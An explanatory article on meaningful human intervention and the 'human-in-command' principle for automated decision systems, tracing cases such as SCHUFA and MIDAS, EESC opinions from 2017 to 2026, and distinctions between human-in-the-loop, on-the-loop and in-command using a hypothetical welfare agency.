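# Meaningful human intervention and human-in-command requirements for automated decision systems

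## What is an automated decision system, and where can a person step in?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, ranking or recommendation used to make one. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, welfare agencies use them to assess claims, and delivery and ride-hailing companies use them to assign work and close accounts. Laws and policies in many places require that a person be able to intervene in such decisions. This requirement is usually called meaningful human intervention, which means involvement by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, and who uses them. A broader requirement, human-in-command, also covers whether an institution should use the system at all.

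*What's in a name?*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, found no consensus definition of an automated decision system and argued for a broad one, even if that would bring users of quite simple tools under the rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which tells federal departments when they must comply with the country's rules, covers software that assists or replaces human judgment. That includes a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of fraud. It also includes a list of rules if somebody had to use discretion to devise them, so a system does not need artificial intelligence to qualify, although many use it. A program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age is not covered, since it leaves nothing to judge.

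### Credit, benefits and suspended accounts

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, scores how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in December 2023.

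*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored. When claimants didn't answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no official involved at any step. A later audit found an error rate of 93%.

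The third case is a driver or courier who is locked out of the app they work through. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and they can lose their income overnight when a company deactivates their accounts. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but all except four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

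### Making a decision and supporting one

MIDAS made decisions itself, whereas SCHUFA argued that its software only supported decisions made by others. The difference matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person consented, that person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. An organisation avoids these duties if it can describe its software as support, which gives it a strong incentive to do so. When campaigners challenged a British tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide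 them". According to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), most systems that public bodies use assist officials rather than replace them.

This defence is weak because a system that only supports a decision can still determine the outcome. In the SCHUFA case, as the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the CJEU relied on the fact that the bank refused applicants with insufficient scores "in almost all cases". The German court that referred the case had also noted that if only the bank made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the applicant's score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have that information. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score.

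The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view by looking at practice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated, regardless of who signs the decision. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such cases and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat it as fully automated. The Canadian guide and the Platform Work Directive cover both software that supports decisions and software that makes them, so they apply either way.

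### One claim at a welfare agency

A hypothetical welfare agency uses a system that assesses 100,000 claims a month and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. An output is wrong if it differs from the one that correctly applying the rules to the true facts would give. With these illustrative numbers, we can ask how many of the 2,000 wrong outputs any given safeguard would reach.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and a claim for income support shows why. A woman applies, and the system collects her form, her employer's payroll reports and the agency's own records. Her employer has just paid her several months of back wages at once, and the software treats this as her regular monthly income. It therefore predicts a probability of only 0.35 that she qualifies. Because this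 is below the agency's threshold of 0.8, the system recommends refusal. The recommendation becomes a decision when an official approves it or, if the agency allows, when nobody objects. The agency then executes the decision by sending her a letter and withholding payment. The effect on her comes last, when her rent is due and she doesn't have the support.

Her case is a wrongful refusal, in which the agency denies a benefit to somebody entitled to it. A wrongful grant is the opposite error, a payment to somebody who does not qualify. The treasury pays for a wrongful grant at first, though the claimant may pay later if the agency demands the money back. Reducing one error usually increases the other. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical test, which will usually flag more harmless lesions if it is adjusted to catch more cancerous ones. If the agency raises its threshold from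 0.8 to 0.9, it will make fewer wrongful grants and more wrongful refusals. The total might stay at 2,000, with more of the harm falling on claimants and less on the treasury. Whoever picks the threshold sets this balance for all claimants before anyone opens an individual file.

People can act at six points around this sequence.

| Point | What a person can do there | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
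| Choosing to use the system | Decide whether to adopt it, and for which kinds of claim | Every claim |
| Setting thresholds | Decide how sure the system must be before it recommends payment | Every claim near the line |
| Approving a case | Read the file, then accept or change the output | One claim, before the decision takes effect |
| Hearing an appeal | Reopen a decision in the light of the claimant's evidence | One claim, often after the harm has begun |
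| Auditing results | Sample past decisions, count errors, look for patterns | Past claims, and later ones if the agency acts on the findings |
| Switching the system off | Pause it or withdraw it | Every claim from that moment on |

Public debate tends to focus on the third row, the official with the file. That official could notice the back wages and save one claimant. An auditor who noticed that the software misreads back wages in general could save all claimants in the same position, but only from the next month onward. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling decision logs at a set rate, with 10% as its example. At the imaginary agency, an accurate auditor would review 10,000 decisions a month and should expect to find about 200 errors. The checklist also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the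 whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. The Platform Work Directive ties auditing to the last row of the table by requiring companies to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years. If they find violations of workers' rights or a high risk of discrimination, they must take the necessary steps, which can include modifying the system or ending its use.

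Appeals can correct wrongful refusals but almost never wrongful grants. Unlike the woman with the back wages, a claimant who receives money by mistake has no motive to complain and may not know of the mistake. Some governments set up the approval stage in a similar way, so that officials review only possible refusals. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the software issues the authorisation if its checks find no match and passes the application to national officials if they find one. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate likewise automated only positive answers in family immigration and citizenship cases. Officials therefore review the cases where a mistake would hurt the applicant most, but none of them looks at a wrongful grant.

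Any design that sends only some cases to a person depends on correctly identifying which cases need review. The EDPS says that a welfare system should hand over claims that do not fit its criteria, such as when income records conflict with declared income, but warns that systems often cannot assess their own limits. For example, software that misreads back wages as salary has no basis for flagging the claim for review.

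### Reviewers and overrides

A reviewer is a person who checks, approves or can change a system's output in an individual case. Overriding means setting aside, changing or reversing an output, or stopping the system. The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change.

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs routinely, without forming one's own judgment. It can happen even in a human-in-the-loop design, where no decision takes effect without a person's contribution or approval. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without real judgment does not thereby become an overseer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what the system missed, despite contrary evidence. It can occur without rubber-stamping. For instance, a conscientious reviewer who reads every page may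 see the back wages on a payslip and assume that the software must have allowed for them.

The override rate alone shows very little about how well reviewers do their job. Perfect reviewers at the imaginary agency would override exactly 2% of outputs. Reviewers who reversed 2,000 outputs at random would have the same override rate, but on average they would correct only 40 errors and overturn 1,960 correct decisions, raising the number of wrong decisions from 2,000 to 3,920. A rate near zero might come from an excellent system or from rubber-stamping, and a high rate might reflect diligence, though the EDPS checklist treats frequent intervention as a sign that a system should not be in use yet. The checklist therefore lists the error detection rate alongside override frequency. An agency can calculate the error detection rate only by finding out, independently of the reviewers, which outputs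 were wrong.

### Reasons for wanting a person

Crootof and colleagues found nine roles a human might play in an automated process, including slowing it down and preserving somebody's job. They complain that policymakers seldom say which role they have in mind. Arguments about decisions on individuals rely mainly on four reasons for involving a person.

The most obvious reason to involve a person is to catch errors, including factual mistakes, outputs that suit most people but not the person in question, and systematic bias against a group. Michigan offers some evidence that human review helps. Where a reviewer took part, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, compared with 93% where none did. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to review. Even with review, the error rate was far too high for accusations of fraud.

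Respect for the person affected is a separate reason to involve a human, and it would apply even if the software never made mistakes. On this view, deciding something important about a person by processing data about them treats them as an object. Some hold that a human decision-maker is more respectful simply by being human, which the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called "anachronistic". Crootof and colleagues find a more modest version easier to accept, in which the human shows respect by listening to the claimant, taking account of her circumstances, and giving her a chance to contest the result.

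People also want someone to answer for the outcome. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information and time to decide, but reviewers who lack these may still be blamed. Crootof and colleagues use M.C. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame in place of the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

Democratic control is not listed separately among the nine roles, perhaps because it hardly concerns individual files. It means that people answerable to the public chose the system and could withdraw it. The British visa tool ran from 2015, but the public did not know about it until 2020. In the Netherlands, thousands of families fell into debt after a risk assessment system flagged them in childcare benefit checks, and the government resigned over this in 2021. Palmiotto notes that the system did not take the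 decisions. Having a caseworker review every file would not have informed voters in either country about what their government was using.

Each of these reasons calls for different powers, so a design can satisfy one and fail the rest. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains it needs to understand how the system reached it but, as Crootof and colleagues observe, needs no power to alter it. Suppose the welfare agency appoints an official to meet every refused claimant, listen to her and explain the refusal, with no authority to reverse it. The claimants might feel better treated, but every wrongful refusal would stand. If the agency instead spent the money on auditors who halved the error rate, a thousand fewer claims a month would go wrong, but no claimant would ever speak to anyone. A parliamentary vote to authorise the system would give it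 a democratic basis without helping the woman with the back wages.

An agency can benefit from a reviewer who has no effect. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the scholar Ben Green, who argued that human oversight policies allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and shirk accountability for the harm. The agency can truthfully say that a person approves every refusal, while the system keeps making its 2,000 errors a month.

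## What did the 2017 European Economic and Social Committee opinion ask for?

In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) called for a "human-in-command" approach to artificial intelligence. This addressed whether an agency should use the software at all, which an official who approves refusals one at a time has no say over. The Committee is an EU body whose members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups, and it cannot make law. The EESC's *About* (2010) page quotes the treaty rule that it assists the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission "in an advisory capacity", and its opinions do not bind them.

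The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) decided in September 2016 to write the opinion on its own initiative. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of its Workers' Group, was rapporteur, the member responsible for the draft. Members adopted the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reference INT/806, on 31 May 2017. It appeared in issue C 288 of the EU's Official Journal on 31 August. The Polish text there, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), gives the vote as 159 to 3 with 14 abstentions. The margin was wide even though Robohub's *Livestream* (2017), a notice from the day of the debate, had predicted conflicting views, above all on whether robots should have legal personality.

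Most of the Committee's requests were concrete. It wanted a code of ethics for developing and using AI, standards for checking that systems are safe and explainable, and a European stock of open-source tools and good data. It also wanted a review of EU law in six areas, where the European Parliament's technology assessment unit had found 39 instruments that might need changes, and it supported a ban on autonomous weapons. Its request for a human-in-command approach, in point 1.6, was vaguer. In the English wording that the EESC (2019) repeated in a position paper, this means that developers build AI responsibly and safely, for useful ends, while "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times".

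### Who is in command, and of what

The phrase "human-in-command" occurs four times in the opinion, and its meaning changes. It last appears in point 3.42, at the end of a passage on superintelligence, where being in command means that humanity can stop a machine. Point 3.41 reports Stephen Hawking's warning that general AI, a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, would mean the end of humanity. It adds that some experts therefore want a "kill switch" or reset button for a system that has run out of control. The Committee called for a human-in-command approach, in almost the same words as point 1.6, without backing or rejecting the switch. It then complained that talk of superintelligence was overshadowing the debate about AI already in use.

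Points 3.25 and 3.27 are about employees. The EESC observed that algorithms already often assigned and divided up work without human intervention, and that AI gave employers more ways to monitor staff. It asked for workers to be involved in developing the systems they would work alongside, so that they kept enough autonomy and control. The Committee put "human-in-command" in brackets after this request, and used the term again when it asked, for the same purpose, for education in working with AI from an early age. A nurse who can decide how to use a scheduling tool on her ward would be in command in this sense, although she could not switch off systems elsewhere.

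The opinion deals most closely with automated decisions about individuals in a passage that doesn't use the phrase "human-in-command". In point 3.10 the Committee named mortgage applications, insurance and policing as areas where the output of algorithms increasingly affects people's lives. In point 3.12 it asked for systems that people can understand, check and explain, including after the event. It added that someone must determine which decisions AI may take and when human intervention is desirable or required, but it didn't say who should do this or on what grounds. For the workplace, it partly answered this in point 3.24 by urging governments and the "social partners" (employers' organisations and trade unions) to determine how AI is used.

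Muller connected these choices to the slogan in *Artificial Intelligence*, the EESC's press release about the opinion. She said people needed to be "in command of if, when and how AI is used" in everyday life. According to the release, she meant not only technical control but also that people should decide whether they wanted AI to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions. The words "if, when and how" are not in the opinion, so the idea that human-in-command covers the choice to use a system at all rests more on the rapporteur's explanation than on the text members voted for, although point 3.12 comes close to expressing it.

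The three meanings would lead a welfare agency to do quite different things.

| Where the meaning comes from | Who is in command | What they command | What the agency could offer as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points 1.6 and 3.42 | People in general | Machines, including one that runs out of control | An off switch and somebody authorised to use it |
| Point 3.12 and Muller's explanation | Whoever makes the choice for society | Which decisions software may take | A vote in parliament to let software assess claims |
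| Points 3.25 and 3.27 | The individual worker | Their own job | Caseworkers who helped to design the software |

An agency could offer all three and still refuse income support to the woman whose back wages the software mistook for salary. The opinion largely leaves out the person affected by a decision. The Committee discussed the GDPR in connection with consent and people's access to their data, but did not address the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It came closer to addressing her situation when it later commented on the draft AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and asked for a complaints mechanism so that people could challenge decisions taken solely by an algorithm.

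### Robots, companies and blame

The European Parliament had suggested looking into an "e-personality" for robots, which would make a robot itself liable for the damage it caused. The issue was expected to divide the Committee's members, but in point 3.33 the EESC rejected legal personality for robots and AI in any form. It argued that liability law prevents harm because a manufacturer who expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful. Moving liability to the robot would remove that reason, and the legal form would also be open to abuse.

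The Committee anticipated the objection that the law already treats companies as persons and limits what their owners can lose. It replied that robots differ from companies because a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company. That claim is too strong, since shareholders are not normally liable for the debts of an insolvent company. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it. A robot with no assets of its own would be a worse defendant than most companies, and its maker would benefit.

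This point gives a reason, missing from the idea of human-in-command, why a person must stay responsible as well as in control. It also indicates who that person should be, since the Committee was worried about makers escaping liability. The reviewer who ends up as a "moral crumple zone", by contrast, is usually a junior employee of the organisation that bought the system. A rule that only required some human to be answerable would be satisfied by blaming that employee.

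### What would count as keeping control?

The opinion contains no test for any of its three meanings. How strict "at all times" is depends on whether people must exercise control continuously or only be able to, and the language versions differ on this. The EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the Dutch text that the Committee's single market section had approved earlier in May, states in point 1.6 that people "will retain" control and in point 3.42 that they "will be able to" go on retaining it. The Polish text refers to ability in both places.

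The opinion can be read as requiring people to exercise control or only to be able to. Under the first reading, someone at the imaginary agency must attend to all 100,000 claims a month. Under the second, a single manager with access to the off switch is enough, and the 2,000 monthly errors will continue until that manager has some reason to use it. Point 3.8, under which systems should go into use only if they meet specific safety requirements, comes closest to a requirement that a system could fail. The Committee left those safety requirements for policymakers, specialists, companies and civil society organisations to work out together.

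A year later, Muller was more definite. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reported that she wanted the degree of risk to determine who decides. A person should take high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could take other decisions as long as a person could explain its "reasons", which is how she understood the requirement to be "in command".

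That could work as a test, since an organisation either can or cannot produce someone who can explain a given refusal. It would have helped the woman with the back wages, because an official who had to account for the figures would probably have noticed that one month's income was far higher than the rest. But someone who can explain a refusal may not be able to reverse it. Much also depends on where high risk begins, and a cautious agency and a hurried one would disagree about whether a refusal of income support qualifies.

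The Committee was covering 11 subjects, from toys that collect data to cyberwarfare, and no single test of control would suit all of them, so it would be unfair to expect too much precision from the original text. An advisory body can still get an idea onto the agenda of those who write the rules, and there are signs that this one did. In March 2018 the Commission announced a group of experts on AI, and EU Reporter relayed Muller's view that the announcement fully took on board the opinion's requests. This is weak evidence on its own, because she was assessing the influence of her own work. Stix (2021), in *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, gives more independent support by treating the opinion as one of three documents that showed the importance EU actors attached to "human-centric" and ethical AI. The expert group published its own definition of human-in-command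 in 2019.

### From the Committee to employers and unions

The Committee raised the point about work again in October 2018, when it asked the Commission to define the relationship between humans and machines in its forthcoming ethics guidelines, so that people would not become subordinate to machines, according to Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI* (2018). It returned to the subject in the EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), with a new rapporteur, Franca Salis-Madinier. Point 1.7 of the German version states that trustworthy AI requires human control over the machine, and a footnote refers back to the 2017 opinion. It adds that where a system cannot be explained, citizens and consumers must at least receive information about its limits and risks.

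The phrase was also used outside the EU. The International Labour Organization's Global Commission on the Future of Work recommended a human-in-command approach in its January 2019 report, *Work for a Brighter Future*. Unlike the 2017 opinion, it required that humans take the final decisions affecting work. This condition is narrower than Muller's "if, when and how" because it covers only the decision itself, not the choice to introduce the system. It is also easier to apply. A platform whose software closes a courier's account with no person involved plainly fails, although one whose staff approve every closure without looking might pass.

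European employers' organisations and trade unions signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in 2020. One of its four subjects is AI and guaranteeing the "human in control" principle. The employers' text from the 2025 debate, the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), gives that heading and then reports that the agreement requires AI systems to follow the "human in command principle", evidently treating the two phrases as equivalent. But a supervisor can be in control of a system that somebody else decided to install, and under Muller's explanation, that decision is half of what "human in command" means.

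### The vote of January 2025

By 2025 employers and workers had both endorsed the human-in-command principle, but they disagreed sharply about what followed from it. The disagreement arose over another own-initiative opinion, on "pro-worker AI", again with Salis-Madinier as rapporteur. The opinion began as a Workers' Group proposal about the role of trade unions, which the Committee merged with a request from the Polish presidency of the Council. Salis-Madinier told members about machines that hired and fired people without human supervision, and about an Amazon recruitment algorithm that had systematically excluded women.

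The opinion summarised in the EESC's *Pro-worker AI* insisted that "humans remain in control in all human-machine interactions" and called for a new EU legal instrument. Among other things, this would extend provisions of the Platform Work Directive to all workers and require companies to share their data protection impact assessments with workers' representatives. Providers of high-risk systems would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before the systems were used. These proposals are much more specific than anything the Committee had attached to human-in-command in 2017. Several would apply before a system goes live, when people can still decide whether to have it.

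Members of the Employers' Group responded with a counter-opinion, an amendment that would have replaced the whole text. They said AI must always follow the human-in-command principle, but argued that EU legislation on AI already follows it and that data protection, safety and equality law cover the rest, so the EU should enforce the laws it has. They also argued that new legislation would change the framework before anyone had implemented it and would contradict a political commitment to cut reporting requirements by 25%. Stefano Mallia, the group's president, made the same case in a statement carried by BIA's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, saying that the existing framework needed full enforcement so that people followed the principle and that there was "no need for additional legislation".

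The EESC's *Pro-worker AI* (2025) records that three speakers invoked human-in-command during the debate, all of whom had signed the counter-opinion. It does not show any supporter of the opinion using the phrase. A member of the Workers' Group had brought the slogan to the Committee eight years earlier, and the three speakers now used it to argue against the law that the workers' side wanted.

The employers were right that nobody had yet seen how the AI Act's rules for high-risk workplace systems would operate in practice. Their claim that existing law already follows the principle is weaker. Nobody can check it without an agreed test, and some of the supporting detail is shaky. The counter-opinion describes the GDPR as prohibiting fully automated decisions in employment relationships, but the regulation allows exceptions. It also notes that the EU's digital agenda contains 116 pieces of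 legislation. That figure includes digital laws of every kind, so it is a poor measure of how well they protect workers.

The dispute over the Platform Work Directive is more revealing, because the directive's rule that a person must decide on account closures is specific enough to check. The employers cited its provisions on human monitoring and human review among the reasons existing law was sufficient, then asked the Commission not to use the chapter containing them as a model for other workplaces. They argued that the rules suit digital platforms and would discourage other companies from adopting new technology. That may be true, but it means a courier has a guarantee that a warehouse worker under similar software would lack, and it is hard to see how a principle that applies "always" could justify the difference. Sophia Reisecker, who spoke against the counter-opinion, complained that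 it offered no concrete solutions to workers' concerns.

The Committee rejected the counter-opinion by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, and adopted the original opinion by 142 to 103, with 14 abstentions. About 55% of those voting or abstaining supported it, compared with 90% for the 2017 opinion. Because the counter-opinion had won more than a quarter of the votes, the Committee had to append it to the adopted opinion. The next day Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, told the Committee she would push for new legislation on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work*.

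### Agreement and disagreement in 2026

The Committee returned to near-unanimity on a broader subject in January 2026, when it adopted an opinion on the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to speed up the use of AI, by 212 votes to none with 8 abstentions (EESC, 2026). It praised the strategy for aligning with the AI Act's "human-centric approach" and called for effective measures to ensure trust. In March it adopted an opinion on the quality of employment, which the EESC (2026) summarized as a call for AI to make work safer, fairer and more fulfilling. Employers and unions can both support such general aims, but they are much less likely to agree on who may stop a system or reverse its output.

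That argument continued outside the Committee. CEC European Managers, an association of managers, described an exchange of views in which the employers' federation BusinessEurope defended the framework adopted in 2024 and wanted member states to be free to adapt the rules to their circumstances. The European Trade Union Confederation wanted the forthcoming Quality Jobs Act to include legislation on AI at work. Its list of demands, which industriAll Europe published, opens with the human-in-command principle, which the confederation interprets as including a right for workers "to challenge and overturn automated decisions". Unlike the 2017 text, this version would give the person affected some power over the result. It does not specify who would rule on a challenge, so a courier might have to appeal to the same company that closed their account.

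## How does human-in-command differ from human-in-the-loop?

A person in the loop contributes to individual decisions, while people in command decide whether, when and how an institution uses the system. At the welfare agency, a caseworker who approves each refusal is in the loop, and the managers who chose the software and could withdraw it are in command. In a third arrangement, human-on-the-loop, the system decides by default while a person watches and can step in. All three terms appear in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission.

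### The expert group's definitions

The group repeated its definitions a year later in the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist that organisations use to assess their own systems. It defined human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". At the welfare agency, each claim is one decision cycle, so a caseworker could change or block any result. The group added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".

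Under the group's definition of human-on-the-loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. A supervisor could help set up the agency's software and then watch how it performs. The definition does not specify whether the supervisor could stop a particular refusal.

Human-in-command is the broadest of the three. It means being able to oversee everything the system does, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. The group's examples include deciding not to use the system, setting how much discretion people keep while using it, and making sure that somebody can override its decisions. This is close to the phrase "if, when and how" that Catelijne Muller, a member of the group who co-led its work on the checklist, had used to explain the 2017 opinion.

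The definitions overlap in some cases. Deciding not to use the software "in a particular situation" could mean the agency doesn't use it for any self-employed claimants, or that one caseworker ignores it for one difficult file. The word "capability" is a bigger problem. Suppose the software sends out each refusal after five days unless a caseworker objects. The caseworker can intervene in every claim, and so is in the loop by the group's definition, but the refusals would still go out if no caseworker reviewed them.

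### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux distinguish more sharply between being in the loop and on the loop, based on what causes a decision. A person is in the loop if and only if a decision process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if and only if the process produces decisions by default, when nobody outside it intervenes, but that person could prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. One can tell them apart by asking whether decisions would still go out if the person were absent.

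The same distinction appears in an older ten-level scale of automation, which runs from human to machine control. The scale originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance. In the 2000 version that Baum and Laux use, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if a person approves it. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind, from approving an action before it happens to stopping one that will otherwise go ahead.

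The difference matters most when claims go unreviewed. If the welfare agency works at level 5 and has too few caseworkers to keep up, claims pile up and people entitled to money wait for it. At level 6, refusals go out on time even if no caseworker has read them, so wrong ones go uncorrected.

A required signature counts as a gate even if the signer never reads the file, whereas a supervisor who watches a decision without intervening has no causal effect on it. Baum and Laux still see value in this supervision because the supervisor would have stopped a faulty decision.

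Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop can also depend on what counts as one process. One paper describes a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Benefit systems can be mixed in the same way. If software pays approved claims automatically but needs an official's signature for a refusal, the process as a whole fits neither definition and has to be split in two. The official is in the loop for refusals, and there may be nobody in or on the loop for payments.

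### Intervening before, during and after

Baum and Laux distinguish three ways of being on the loop. In synchronous control, a person can stop a decision before it takes effect. Control is still synchronous if the agency's software holds its refusals all week and a supervisor checks them on Friday before their release.

Asynchronous control comes too late for the decision under review. An auditor who reads last month's log, for example, can only improve later decisions.

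In anticipatory control, people set limits before the system runs. The car's emergency braking acts too quickly for a driver to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. Likewise, the welfare agency could block the software from refusing anyone whose income has more than doubled since the previous month, and send those claims to a caseworker. That rule would have sent the claim of the woman with the back wages to a caseworker. It relies only on the payroll figures, so the software would not have to detect its own error.

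Any design choice limits what a system will do later, so Baum and Laux add conditions to separate anticipatory control from ordinary design. The limit must apply to a live process in a specific setting, and people must be able to revise it after seeing the results. They regard this as a different kind of control from the other two because it concerns which decisions the system may make rather than whether a given decision was acceptable.

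None of these positions guarantees that a person thinks independently. In what Baum and Laux call a complementary arrangement, the person could have reached the same judgment without the system, as when a judge weighs a reoffending score alongside the rest of the case. In a hybrid arrangement, the system shapes the person's judgment. Their example is a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care and gradually comes to see danger as its predictive models represent it. A supervisor at the welfare agency who had learned from the software which claims look suspicious would have a working switch but little independent basis for deciding when to use it.

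### Where human-in-command fits

Baum and Laux do not mention human-in-command because they deal with people's involvement while a system is running, so the comparison here is not theirs. The closest match in their scheme is anticipatory control. If the agency's board bars the software from refusing claims with irregular income, reviews the results every quarter and adjusts the limit, it exercises anticipatory control. It also sets levels of human discretion, which is one of the expert group's examples of being in command. Withdrawing the software fits the scheme too, because the definition of on-the-loop covers overriding the process itself.

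The scheme does not cover the choice not to adopt a system, because each definition assumes a decision process that somebody is running. If the board considers the software and rejects it, no such process exists, so nobody can be in or on its loop. Yet the board has used the most far-reaching power that human-in-command includes. It has avoided the 2,000 errors the software would have made each month, although caseworkers deciding alone would also make errors, possibly more.

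Human-in-command also depends on authority, whereas the gate and the switch describe only cause and effect. A technician at the software company who can change the approval threshold has a form of anticipatory control but no right to decide whether the agency should use the software. A minister may have that right but not know that the threshold exists. An institution is in command only if someone has the right to make the choice and can get it carried out.

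### The welfare agency under each design

| Design | Who acts, and when | What they see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A caseworker, before each decision takes effect | One claimant's file and the software's recommendation | Patterns across many claims |
| Human-on-the-loop | A supervisor, while the software issues decisions | Refusal rates, alerts and any files they choose to open | Errors that look normal in the totals |
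| Human-in-command | The board, before launch and at regular reviews | Test results, audits, complaints and costs | Errors in single claims, and faults that nobody has reported |

Suppose the software refuses 30,000 of the 100,000 monthly claims, and 300 of those refusals result from misread back wages. With a human in the loop, each of the 300 claimants has a caseworker who could check the payslip and see the error. If caseworkers notice it half the time, 150 claimants get their money and 150 do not. But if the agency spreads the files evenly among 100 caseworkers, each sees only about three of these claims a month and could easily take them for isolated mistakes.

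The supervisor on the loop sees all the figures in one place, but they are little help in finding this fault. The refusal rate is 30%, and it would be 29.7% without the fault. If the software has misread back wages since its first day, the rate has never jumped, so nothing on the screen looks unusual. The supervisor would have to find the fault by opening the right file by luck or following up a complaint. Once the supervisor understands it, however, a single correction spares about 300 people a month from wrongful refusal.

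The board never sees a payslip, but before launch it could have insisted that the developers test the software on claims with irregular income, and kept those claims with caseworkers until the software passed. This would have protected all 300 claimants without anyone having to spot an error in a live case. But somebody on the board would have had to think of irregular income, and board members are often unaware of complications like back wages that caseworkers know about.

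### Combining the designs

An agency can use all three designs at once, and the expert group's checklist allows organisations to tick as many as apply. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene, and in a position to do so, to reduce its risks substantially. Their reason for combining the designs is that a caseworker who must approve every claim is part of the process, which makes it harder to stand back and judge it. If the agency has nobody else to watch individual decisions, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent should review patterns across decisions or check legal compliance. Caseworkers can help by reporting the mistakes they find.

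An agency can have a human approve every case and still have no human in command. Suppose the agency's former managers bought the software, and the supplier now raises the threshold for recommending payment from 0.8 to 0.9 in a routine update, so more people are refused. Caseworkers still approve each refusal and can reject any recommendation, so the approval step works as intended. But nobody at the agency chose the new threshold or has a contractual right to decline the update, and no manager is responsible for deciding whether to keep the software.

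People can also choose to use an automated system without taking part in its individual decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency chose to use MIDAS, but MIDAS issued fraud accusations against claimants without any official taking part.

Moving from one oversight design to another is a decision for whoever is in command. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found near-universal agreement that human-in-the-loop is the current default, and many interviewees expected a shift to human-on-the-loop. One interviewee, talking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. A caseworker who sees one file at a time is badly placed to decide how much confidence is enough. In a defence surveillance case from the same study, the law already ruled out a human-on-the-loop design, whatever the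 technology could do, because it required human responsibility for lethal decisions.

### Can anyone enforce "in command"?

One objection to human-in-command is that it is too vague to enforce. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves the term for cases where people must keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives, such as public policy and defence. Yet its example is a researcher in a clinical trial who reviews the software's predictions of safety risks and approves, changes or rejects its recommendations. This approval step closely resembles the paper's example of human-in-the-loop, in which a researcher checks the software's selection of trial participants. If specialists have trouble distinguishing the terms, an inspector would struggle to show that an agency had failed to be in command.

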